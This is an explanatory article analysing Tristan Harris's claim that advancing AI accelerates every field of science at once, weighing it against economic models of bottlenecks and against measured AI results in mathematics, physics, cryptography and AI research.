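# Tristan Harris's claim that advances in intelligence advance every other field at once

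## What Harris said, and what he uses it to argue

Tristan Harris is an American technology critic who argues that artificial intelligence (AI) differs from every technology before it. An advance in rocketry does not advance biology, he says, or vice versa, but an advance in general intelligence advances every field of science and technology at once, because they all depend on intelligence. Harris uses this claim to warn about AI. Some people who want to build AI faster treat the same claim as their best reason for hurrying.

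Harris worked at Google as a design ethicist, studying how products compete for people's attention. In 2018 he co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, with Aza Raskin, the designer who invented the infinite scroll. The two became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. In January 2023, by Harris's account, acquaintances inside AI companies called to say that a large jump in capability was coming and to ask for help raising the alarm. They meant GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released that March.

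### "The AI Dilemma", March 2023

Harris and Raskin responded with a talk in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. A podcast version, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), followed two weeks later. They did not compare the new AI with rocketry when they explained what set it apart. They made three other statements that come close to the later claim, but all three are narrower.

Raskin said that "any advance in any one part of the AI world" had become an advance in every part. He was describing a real change in how researchers build AI. Computer vision, speech recognition, speech synthesis and image generation used to be separate disciplines with their own methods and textbooks, and a specialist in one often could not follow papers from another. Then in 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that works on sequences. To train one, engineers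 hide part of a sequence and adjust the network until it predicts the missing part well. Text is already a sequence of words, and DNA is a sequence of chemical letters. An image becomes a sequence if you cut it into small patches and line them up, and a recording becomes one if you slice it into short sounds. The same design could therefore work for all of them, and a better way to train it improved the tools of many subfields together. Harris added that researchers who had been making gains of two or three percent in their own areas were now all "contributing to one curve."

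This earlier claim covers only fields within AI, where gains spread because the subfields came to share the same software. Rocket engineering and cell biology share nothing like that, so the later claim about all of science needs a different reason, which Harris did not spell out until 2025.

Raskin also contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, saying that "nukes don't make stronger nukes" but "AI makes stronger AI." As examples, he said that researchers had gotten a language model to write its own training text and keep whatever raised its test scores, and that another model had learned to speed up computer code. He added that OpenAI's transcription program, Whisper, could turn videos and podcasts into more training text. These are all examples of AI improving AI, and even rapid improvement of this kind would leave open how much the better AI helps chemistry or medicine.

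Harris then called AI "an arms race to strengthen every other arms race," and mentioned people making bioweapons. This statement extends beyond computing and is the closest of the three to the later claim, though it is about rivalry and weapons rather than science in general. Raskin followed with a joke that if you teach an AI to fish, it will teach itself biology, chemistry and oceanography, and then fish all the fish to extinction.

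### The full claim, 2025 and 2026

Harris kept returning to the race and the feedback loop over the following year. In September 2023 he attended the US Senate's first AI Insight Forum, where lawmakers heard from technology executives, union leaders and other experts. That week, in Fox Business' *Tech ethics expert warns AI race will 'end in tragedy'*, he warned about the danger of leaving AI on its current path. Deciphr AI's notes on *Joe Rogan Experience #2076*, a December 2023 conversation with both men, include the line "AI can make AI better" and the term "omni-use" for a technology that people can use for any purpose.

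Harris came closer to making the claim in *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris*, a 22 February 2024 episode of the business podcast How I Built This. He said that an AI that could do every kind of mental labor, including scientific and research labor, would be "a new kind of power" and would put its owner ahead of everybody else. But he mentioned science as one item in a list with stock trading and military strategy, and he still did not contrast AI with technologies that help only their own field.

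The earliest full statement found is Harris's TED talk in Vancouver on 9 April 2025. Harris's *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (2025) has the words he spoke on stage, and Harris's *The Narrow Path* (2025) is an edited text of the talk. He made the argument again that November to the interviewer Steven Bartlett, in The Diary Of CEO's *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). He gave a shorter version, without the rocketry comparison, in a conversation with Chris Williamson on the podcast Modern Wisdom, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed.

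| Date | Source | Reason Harris gave | Result he predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Harris, TED talk as spoken | Intelligence is "the basis for all scientific and technological progress" | "an explosion of scientific and technical capability" |
| April 2025 | Harris, TED talk as edited | None | AI can "accelerate progress in every field of science and technology simultaneously" |
| 27 November 2025 | The Diary Of A CEO | "science and technology is all done by human thinking" | "an explosion of all scientific and technological development everywhere" |
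| 2 April 2026 | The Singju Post, Modern Wisdom | Intelligence is the basis of all new science, technology and military development | "an explosion of new science, new technology, new military technology" |

On stage at TED, Harris predicted an explosion. In the edited text, he wrote only that better AI has "the power to" accelerate progress, but he added that it would do so in every field simultaneously. The edited version is thus more cautious about the size of the effect but makes a broader claim about its reach. Harris used "explosion" again in both of the later interviews, so it was hardly a slip in a live talk.

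Harris gave his most complete reasoning in the interview with Bartlett. He said that a discovery in rocketry does not advance biomedicine, energy production or coding. But people have produced all of science and technology by thinking through problems, he argued, so whoever automates that thinking gets faster development in every field.

Harris has put numbers on the claim at least once. In March 2026 he told Nate Hagens, host of the podcast The Great Simplification, that AI could bring economic growth of 15 percent a year by automating all of science, with a hundred years of scientific progress happening in one. A century of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year multiplies an economy about sevenfold. Growth at 15 percent would take about 14 years to do the same. If both of Harris's figures were right, most of the new science would take a long time to change what the economy produces, a delay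 he did not discuss.

Raskin also made the full comparison to the journalist Shane Smith in 2026, in almost the same words as the TED talk, according to Sozai's transcript *The AI Dilemma*, which shares its title with the 2023 presentation. He still uses the older line as well. In Masters of Scale's *The race no one can win*, he repeated that nukes don't make better nukes, and said that whoever first automates the improvement of AI could in theory gain a runaway lead.

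### Forerunners

The idea that intelligence is the one invention behind all the others is much older than Harris's version. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design better ones. It would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. Because Good's argument depends on machine design, it is closer to "AI makes stronger AI" than to the rocketry comparison.

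Harris takes a slogan for this claim from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company Google DeepMind. As Harris quoted it to Bartlett, the company's business plan was to "first solve intelligence and then use that to solve everything else." Harris and Raskin both like to replace "solve" with "dominate."

A third influence is Daniel Schmachtenberger, a writer on global risk whom Harris often quotes. He and Hagens discussed AI at length in The Great Simplification's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). Hagens described AI as an accelerant, like a turbo button in a video game, for a world economy that already uses up the planet too fast. Schmachtenberger used the plow to explain why nobody can easily decline such a technology. A people that refused to yoke and beat an ox, out of respect for the animal, would grow less food and have fewer children than its neighbors, and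 would eventually lose to them. He said a technology becomes "obligate" once it gives its users a competitive advantage.

### What the claim is for

At TED, Harris said the claim explains why more money has gone into AI than into any other technology. In the edited text, he added that it is why countries are racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all or nearly all the mental work that people can do. With Bartlett, he compared AI to "a power pump" that pumps economic, scientific and military advantage. He said whoever has AGI first would have the best military planner, business strategist, stock trader and hacker together. According to Harris, the people in the race see lawsuits, job losses and rising energy prices as minor compared with that prize, and they fear that someone with worse values will win if they hold back. He said the companies care so much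 about programming because a company that automates it can go on to automate AI research, and could then run a hundred million copies of an AI researcher where it now employs a few thousand people.

The race argument requires only that the people who run the companies believe the claim, whether or not it is true. Harris made this point to Bartlett, saying that those spending the trillions believe it even if listeners don't. Some of his evidence is private conversation, which outsiders cannot check. There is also public evidence, including Hassabis's slogan and *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. In it, Amodei tried to estimate how much AI might speed up progress in various fields, and named physical health, mental health and economic development among those that excite him most.

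The claim explains the investment in AI less well on its own. Harris and Raskin also say that the companies want to replace paid workers and collect what employers now spend on wages. That could attract an investor who doesn't expect any explosion in science.

Tristan Harris infers from the claim that a technology with so much reach deserves more care than any other. Others who accept the claim can conclude that AI should move faster, because if it speeds up everything, every month of delay postpones cures, cheap energy and everything else. Harris described this view fairly in 2026 on *Making Sense*, a podcast hosted by the writer Sam Harris. He said that for technology optimists such as Peter Diamandis and Guillaume Verdon, the biggest risk is going too slowly, because people with cancer will die waiting. (He took up the hope that AI will cure cancer in *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure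 Cancer*, an April 2026 episode of his own podcast for the Center for Humane Technology.) Company leaders have a further reason to hurry, because they want to get there before a rival does. The claim cannot settle this dispute, since both sides agree that AI will be enormously powerful and disagree about whether people can control that power and who will hold it.

Harris responds to the optimists that AI's benefits and dangers come from the same capability. If intelligence is general, nobody can advance it for medicine without also advancing it for weapons. He told Hagens that AI therefore combines "a positive infinity of benefit" with an equally unlimited risk. He added on Making Sense that the two do not cancel out, because an engineered pathogen could destroy the society that would use new cancer drugs, and the drugs could not stop the pathogen.

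The example is good, but the general rule he drew from it, that upsides do not prevent downsides, is too strong. AI that helps design vaccines or repair insecure software does prevent some harms. The Rogan conversation included a call for "defense dominant" AI, which would make no sense if the rule always held. Much depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and we can't tell which from the claim that it helps every field.

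To give a sense of scale, Harris borrows Amodei's image of a country of geniuses in a data center. He gives this country a million inhabitants, all at the level of Nobel Prize winners, who never sleep and work for less than the minimum wage. The Manhattan Project, he told the TED audience, had about 50 scientists of that level for some five years, and it produced the atomic bomb. (In "The AI Dilemma" he had used the same project for another purpose, comparing the warnings from AI companies to a phone call from Robert Oppenheimer in 1944.)

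Harris's comparison shows how much thinking a million scientists could do, but it leaves out the factories the project needed. Fifty scientists working for five years put in 250 years of work. A million scientists would put in as much in a little over two hours, even at ordinary human speed. They still would not have had a bomb by then, because the huge plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, which took most of the project's money, also took years to build and run.

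Finally, Harris uses the claim to make his broadest argument, telling Williamson that AI multiplies power while wisdom does not grow to match. He cited Schmachtenberger's saying that the power of gods calls for the wisdom, love and prudence of gods. His precedents were social media and industrial chemistry, which produced new materials but also "forever chemicals" that he said would cost more than the world's annual output to clean up. Williamson asked why wisdom can't be programmed too, and Harris replied that in some ways it can. Designers already know, for instance, that videos which play automatically are bad for people. Companies keep them because any company that dropped them would lose users to the others, and changing that would take a rule binding all of them.

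This is a reasonable reply, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim. Governing technology well also requires thinking. If incentives and the need for agreement hold it back even after the thinking is done, then more intelligence does not advance every human undertaking at the same rate. The same could be true of some sciences.

### A weak form and a strong form

Harris moves between two claims that need different evidence. The weak claim is that better AI helps many fields at the same time, by different amounts. The edited TED text comes close to this if "every" is read loosely. The strong claim, which Harris made on stage, and also to Bartlett and Williamson, is that automating intelligence causes an explosion of progress in all fields. Useful results from AI in several unrelated sciences would be enough to support the weak claim but not to establish the strong one, which also requires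 that thinking be the main limit on progress in each field.

Both forms of the claim include the idea that no other technology works this way, which could be false even if the rest of the claim is true. Electricity and computing also spread through many fields, and economists call such cases general-purpose technologies.

Harris needs only the weak form of his claim to warn that benefits and dangers share one source. His warning that power is outrunning wisdom would be much less urgent without the strong form, because slow, uneven progress would give governments more time to catch up.

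## Whether the argument holds in theory

Harris has not laid out his argument step by step, but what he told Bartlett amounts to this:

1. An advance in an ordinary field, such as rocketry, stays in that field.
2. All science and technology comes from thinking.
3. AI automates thinking.
4. Therefore AI speeds up every field at once.

The conclusion depends on what Harris says about thinking. He needs the remark about rocketry only to show that AI is unique.

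### Do advances stay in their own fields?

The remark about rocketry is false if read literally. In 1912 the German physicist Max von Laue and his colleagues found that a crystal scatters X-rays into a regular pattern of spots. William and Lawrence Bragg soon worked out how to use such patterns to calculate the positions of atoms, first in simple crystals such as salt. Forty years later Rosalind Franklin and her student Raymond Gosling aimed X-rays at fibers of DNA, and one of their photographs showed a cross of dark smudges that indicated a helix. James Watson and Francis Crick used that photograph and Franklin's measurements to build their model of the double helix in 1953.

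Rocketry has helped biology too. Rockets carry the satellites that biologists use to follow tagged whales and birds across oceans. Ecologists have used Landsat satellite images to measure forest loss since the 1970s. Geologists use navigation satellites to measure how far the continents drift each year.

Economists call these benefits spillovers. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016), in *Innovation Network*, measured them with 1.8 million US patents. A patent cites the earlier patents it builds on, so citations show which fields learn from which. They sorted the patents into 36 fields and used pre-1995 citations between different fields to predict how much each field would patent over the next ten years. Earlier patenting in the fields that a field draws on explained 55 percent of the differences in patenting between fields, partly because big fields tend to stay big. It explained 14 percent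 of the rises and falls within each field.

Most knowledge stayed in or near its original field, though. A year after an invention, 81 percent of the citations to it came from the same broad category of technology, one of only six. After ten years the share was still 75 percent. Advances can matter a good deal to neighboring disciplines but "rarely those very far away," according to Kerr's *Innovation network* (2016), a summary of the same research.

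Citations probably miss some of the influence between the most distant fields. A chemist who uses a computer to find a drug has no reason to cite the patents on the computer, and X-ray crystallography reached biology as a tool in much the same way.

Harris's claim makes more sense as a claim about how much, and how quickly, an advance in one field helps others. An advance in rocketry usually does little for biology, and any benefit can take decades to arrive. The patent evidence mostly supports Harris's claim when it is read this way.

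### Is AI the only technology that works this way?

In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg argued that general-purpose technologies spread through the economy, keep improving, and make research more productive in the industries that use them. Their examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. The effect on other industries' research is close to the one Harris says only AI has.

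Harris's claim is even closer to an older idea, the "invention of a method of inventing," which is how the economist Zvi Griliches described hybrid corn in 1957. Hybrid corn was more a way for breeders to produce a suitable variety for each region than a single invention. Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern argued in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (2018) that deep learning, the method behind today's AI, could be both a general-purpose technology and a new method of inventing. They pointed to the rapid growth after 2009 in papers applying machine learning to problems outside computer science.

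So Harris is describing a known kind of technology, and earlier examples of it did not make economic growth explode. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet people are nowhere near 100 million times more productive. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he adds that many earlier inventions also automated parts of research. Growth in US income per person still stayed at about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet.

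The best reason to think AI is different from earlier tools is that it may do the research itself. The printing press spread what people had already worked out. A computer does the calculation a scientist asks for, but the scientist has to decide what to calculate and which hypothesis to test. An AI that could make those decisions would do the part of research that every earlier tool left to people. It could also work on improving AI, which is the feedback loop that Raskin described.

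AI might also increase the spillovers that Harris says are missing elsewhere. As knowledge grows, each researcher can master a smaller share of it, a problem economists call the burden of knowledge. A model trained on both the physics and the biology literature might identify a useful connection decades before two human specialists would have met and found it.

The argument depends on AI doing most of a researcher's job. If AI does only some of the tasks, however well, it is in the same category as computing.

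### How much faster would research go?

Harris is right that all science requires thinking, but this doesn't show that thinking is what limits scientific progress. Researchers also wait for cells to grow, for time on a telescope, and for equipment to arrive. The slowest necessary step, or bottleneck, limits the whole project however fast the other steps become.

You can work out the effect with a short formula. Let s be the share of a project's time that goes into thinking, and k the number of times faster that thinking becomes:

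speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight months of thinking and two of laboratory work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the thinking takes 0.8 months and the laboratory work still takes two, so the whole project takes 2.8 months and is about 3.6 times faster. If thinking takes up only three of the ten months, the same AI cuts the total to 7.3 months, which is about 1.4 times faster. These shares are illustrations, not measurements of real fields.

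| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 2 times faster | Thinking 10 times faster | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In the bottom row, going from ten times faster to infinitely fast makes almost no difference, so a million geniuses would finish that project barely sooner than one good assistant.

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, extends it to a laboratory that has a fixed budget and can move money between tasks. About a third of US research spending goes to things other than staff. If machines became infinitely good at everything that third pays for, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5. Jones gets 2.25, because the laboratory can spend what it saves on the slow tasks. But better software does not improve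 a particle accelerator, and if only half of that third improves, his figure drops to 1.44.

Research speeds up much more when AI takes over work that people do now. With unlimited intelligence, taking over a quarter of human research tasks would make research up to 4 times faster, and taking over 90 percent would make it up to 225 times faster. The 225-fold figure also assumes unlimited improvement in laboratory equipment, so it is an upper limit rather than a forecast. To make research ten times faster, AI would have to take over about half of human researchers' work, however good it was at the rest.

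These results assume that good work on one task cannot easily make up for slow work on another. Jones has some evidence for this from an earlier study he co-wrote, which estimated the strength of the effect in hundreds of fields. The estimate for the typical field was close to the value he uses here. But that study compared teams with different people in them, and replacing people with machines might work differently.

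His model allows for something like Harris's explosion in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is mental. In drug development or particle physics, where experiments take up much more of the effort, even superintelligence might bring only a modest gain. The weak form of the claim is still easy to defend, but the strong form's claim about "all" fields is harder to defend because the same AI could transform one field and barely speed up another.

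People also disagree about how much of the thinking AI can do. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI has improved quickly on tasks where a computer or a person can easily check the answer, but they see a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. This result can go out of date quickly, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

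### Weak links in the economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They concluded that bottlenecks could hold growth back even after extensive automation, but that growth could explode if AI took over every task involved in making goods and producing ideas.

Charles Jones now calls the bottlenecks "weak links." One inspiration for the idea was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold. The quality of the other parts could not make up for the failed seals.

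Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that making software infinitely productive would raise total US output by only about 2 percent, since software makes up about 2 percent of the economy. Doing the same for all mental work that people could do remotely, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Under a more generous assumption about this, output would more than triple.

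They also simulated what happens when automation speeds up research and research leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at their historical pace, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines across the whole economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes anything real once income is infinite, but the simulation does show that weak links can delay an explosion in growth without preventing it.

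These figures come from a preliminary version of the paper. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) cites 13 percent growth for the fastest case in 2040. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones allows. Even 13 percent is below the 15 percent growth that Harris mentioned to Hagens. The main disagreement is about when the last tasks that need people will disappear, and economic history offers little evidence about that.

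Economic growth is also an imperfect test of a claim about science. A proof in number theory adds almost nothing to output. A drug that gives people ten more healthy years could benefit them far more than growth figures would show, a possibility that Conversable Economist also raises. Slow growth would therefore be stronger evidence against Harris's economic forecast than against his claim about discovery.

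### Can intelligence get around the bottlenecks?

Amodei took up this problem in the same essay that gave Harris his country of geniuses. He proposed that people think about the "marginal returns to intelligence," meaning how much a task gains from each extra bit of intelligence. He expected the gains to run into limits. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, covers his five limiting factors:

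- Experiments take time, because cells and machines work at their own speed.
- Some questions need data that nobody has collected yet.
- Some systems are too complex to predict well.
- People have to give permission, take part or change their habits.
- The laws of physics rule some things out.

Harris borrows Amodei's image of the geniuses but says much less about these limits. Amodei considers only the laws of physics absolute. He argues that the other limits will hold back progress at first, but that intelligence will then be used to get around many of them, for example by designing a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on live animals, or by building instruments to collect missing data.

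This is a good reply, because the simple formula treats the time spent on everything except thinking as fixed. The earlier project had three months of thinking and seven of other work. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster and also plans the experiments so well that half of them become unnecessary, the project takes 3.8 months instead of ten, a speed-up of 2.6. That is well above the apparent ceiling of 1.4. Planning experiments better helps more here than any increase in thinking speed.

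How far intelligence can advance a field depends on what is holding that field back. For factories and construction, *The industrial explosion* optimistically estimates that AI could increase physical output about ten times by roughly doubling what each worker produces, making organizations three times more effective and bringing twice as many people into manual work. After that, robots would build more robots. The individual figures are guesses, and the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Robots could build laboratories faster, but a study of whether a treatment works for ten years would still take ten years, unless researchers found an earlier sign they could trust.

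Amodei is similarly cautious about AI that improves AI. He expects this to happen but thinks its effect will be smaller than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence will limit what the better AI can do. He is therefore less confident than Harris that automating AI research would quickly advance every other science, even though he runs one of the companies competing to build advanced AI.

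Kapoor and colleagues think the main limits are human. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organizations change. They criticize the view that superintelligence will overcome these limits, which they call technological determinism, and link to Amodei's essay as an example. This is a little unfair to Amodei, who includes human resistance in his own list of limits. They add that some of the AI industry's strongest critics are also technological determinists. They do not name Harris, but his talk of an explosion "everywhere" fits the description.

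Organizations sometimes have good reasons to adopt new tools slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay with a similar outlook from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

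Kapoor and colleagues are more convincing about the use of discoveries than about the discoveries themselves. Mathematicians can accept a proof without a hospital or regulator changing its procedures. Harris treats "science and technology" as one thing, but new knowledge could arrive quickly while a lack of factories, laws or customers still delayed the technology built on it. People may also be slow to absorb the knowledge itself. Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer argue in Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026) that science aims at understanding as well as solutions, and that people might need generations to learn what a superintelligence knew.

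### Bottlenecks and harm

The same reasoning applies to people who want to use AI to do harm, and here it helps Harris's case. Someone committing fraud or breaking into computer systems works mostly at a keyboard, so AI can speed up nearly all of the job. Someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which slow the work and give others a chance to notice it. AI could still make the work easier, but it removes fewer of the obstacles.

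Charles Jones adds that weak links slow AI's benefits but "may actually speed up the risks." A company has to get every necessary step right to make a useful product, while an attacker may need only one weak link, such as a flaw in a bank's software. Defenders can use AI to find that flaw first, but they still depend on every affected organization to install the repair.

If this is right, some digital harms could arrive years before the cures and cheap energy optimists hope for. Harris usually argues that AI is dangerous because it will speed up everything, but uneven progress could be dangerous too.

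## What has been measured in different fields

Mathematics is the best place to start looking for large effects, because nearly all the work is mental and a computer can check a finished proof line by line.

### Mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

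Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. A fast machine can search for the one case that breaks a conjecture, but these figures don't support the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

A ranking by fame probably overstates the speed-up in ordinary mathematics, though, because AI companies have good reason to aim at famous problems. A count of successes also leaves out the failures. And the newest models may have already solved the problems within their reach during those six months, in which case the pace will drop.

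On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. It fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or about 6 percent of all the problems it tried, and most of the remaining results covered only special cases of a larger problem. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for difficult mathematics.

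Six percent is a remarkable rate for problems that specialists had failed to solve. A mathematician can spend years on one such problem without success. The average result took only about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive subscription, at a very roughly estimated cost of $100 to $1,000.

Harris promises new technology as well as new science, but the mathematics has contributed less to technology so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. He thought it foolish to dismiss them for that reason, because mathematics eventually helps the rest of science and technology advance. But he expected the benefits to come once people had understood the new ideas in the papers, unless they were content to leave that to AI as well.

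### Theoretical computer science and cryptography

The October release also covered the theory of computation, which studies how much time and memory a problem requires. Lance Fortnow, who works in this area, wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the field had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

Three weeks later, in October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an even more surprising result. Under this hypothesis, any method for solving 3-SAT, a standard puzzle about whether a list of true-or-false conditions can all hold at once, must take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI found a method whose time grows more slowly. Anthropic published a second refutation, found by one of its Claude models.

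OpenAI's faster method makes no difference to the companies that solve puzzles of this type every day to check chip designs or plan schedules. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the method's two versions does nothing cleverer than try every possibility unless a puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the method would ever beat the software people already use.

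Within the theory, researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard, and the refutation has removed the support for those results. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) also links to two simpler versions of the proof that researchers posted within days.

In cryptography, the common encryption method RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

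Anyone can confirm these records by multiplying the factors together. AI's contribution is harder to measure because the attempts also depended on powerful hardware and nobody ran the same project without an agent for comparison.

### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physics hasn't had a similar run of breakthroughs, even though theoretical physicists also work mostly by thinking. The best study of the field helps explain why.

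For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for unpublished problems with a definite answer that nobody could guess or look up. They collected 50, on subjects from black holes to fluid flow. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day, while a physicist from a neighboring specialty would need much longer. Five AI agents then tried all 50 without hints, using web search and their own computer programs.

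OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, got 21. Without web search, Astra solved 46. The graders initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the specialists rechecked and found mistakes in their own solutions.

Each agent attempted the full set only once, so the exact scores are a little uncertain. The choice of problems is a bigger limitation. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a new case. They told the specialists to publish any important result rather than contribute it to the set, so the test could not have produced a breakthrough.

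A physicist reaches such a calculation only late in a project, after somebody has built a theory, found a question worth asking about it, and turned that question into something a person or machine can calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are weak at these earlier steps. When asked for new problems, the agents dwelt on details that a physicist would find dull. They were also poor at replacing a problem that proved too hard with an easier one that was just as interesting. The physicists acknowledge that these are impressions rather than measurements.

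A second test, *PHYRD* (2026), gives some evidence that algebra is no longer the only difficulty. It has 63 problems in which an AI must derive a published result and 43 that change the conditions of the original theory. The remaining failures include missing arguments, mistakes about the structure of a theory, and errors in algebra.

The contrast between physics and mathematics suggests that not every bottleneck is physical. Neither field needs a laboratory for most of its daily work. But mathematicians have long lists of precisely stated open problems that an AI company can give a model to work on, while much of the work in physics is deciding what the problem is.

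### AI research

Harris expects companies to automate AI research first and then use the results to speed up everything else. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has looked for signs of this inside one of those companies, Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, studying internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees.

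METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear instructions and clear answers. The estimate comes from an index that combines scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did over the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

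The figure depends on how METR calculates it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other reasonable choices give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

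This is still the best evidence for the feedback loop that Raskin described in 2023. A doubling is large for an industry that was already moving fast, but it is well short of an explosion. However, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR did not try to measure how much the better models then help a chemist or an engineer.

### From faster tasks to finished work

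Most of these studies measure single tasks. To find out whether a whole field is moving faster, researchers have to follow the work until somebody uses it, and gains measured that way look smaller.

Software is a good test, since programmers have taken up AI more eagerly than almost anyone. The researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but raised software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and persuade people to try the product. (A count of releases can miss improvements in quality, so the real benefit could be larger than 30 percent. The downloads make a much larger one less likely.)

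Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a September 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. If they work 40 hours and put all the saved time into equally useful research, they would get about a fifth more done, which is a valuable gain but far less than a century of progress in a year.

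In the same survey, about 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. This is what you would expect if AI helps people think of ideas faster than they can test them. It is weaker evidence than a measurement, because people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them, and a growing backlog might have other causes, such as a cut in a laboratory's budget. Google also sells AI to scientists, though it would have had little reason to invent a growing backlog to promote its product.

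The number of scientific papers has grown. Monthly submissions to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before journals publish them, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October the site limited each person to two papers a month, complaining of "thin papers of narrow scope" in its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose that month, to 42,152. If AI makes papers easier to write, people will write more of them whether or not they have discovered more, so these figures are a poor measure of how fast science is advancing.

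In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, January 2026), Hao, Xu, Li and Evans analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI research covered a range of topics that was about 5 percent narrower, and there was less engagement between papers that built on the same earlier work.

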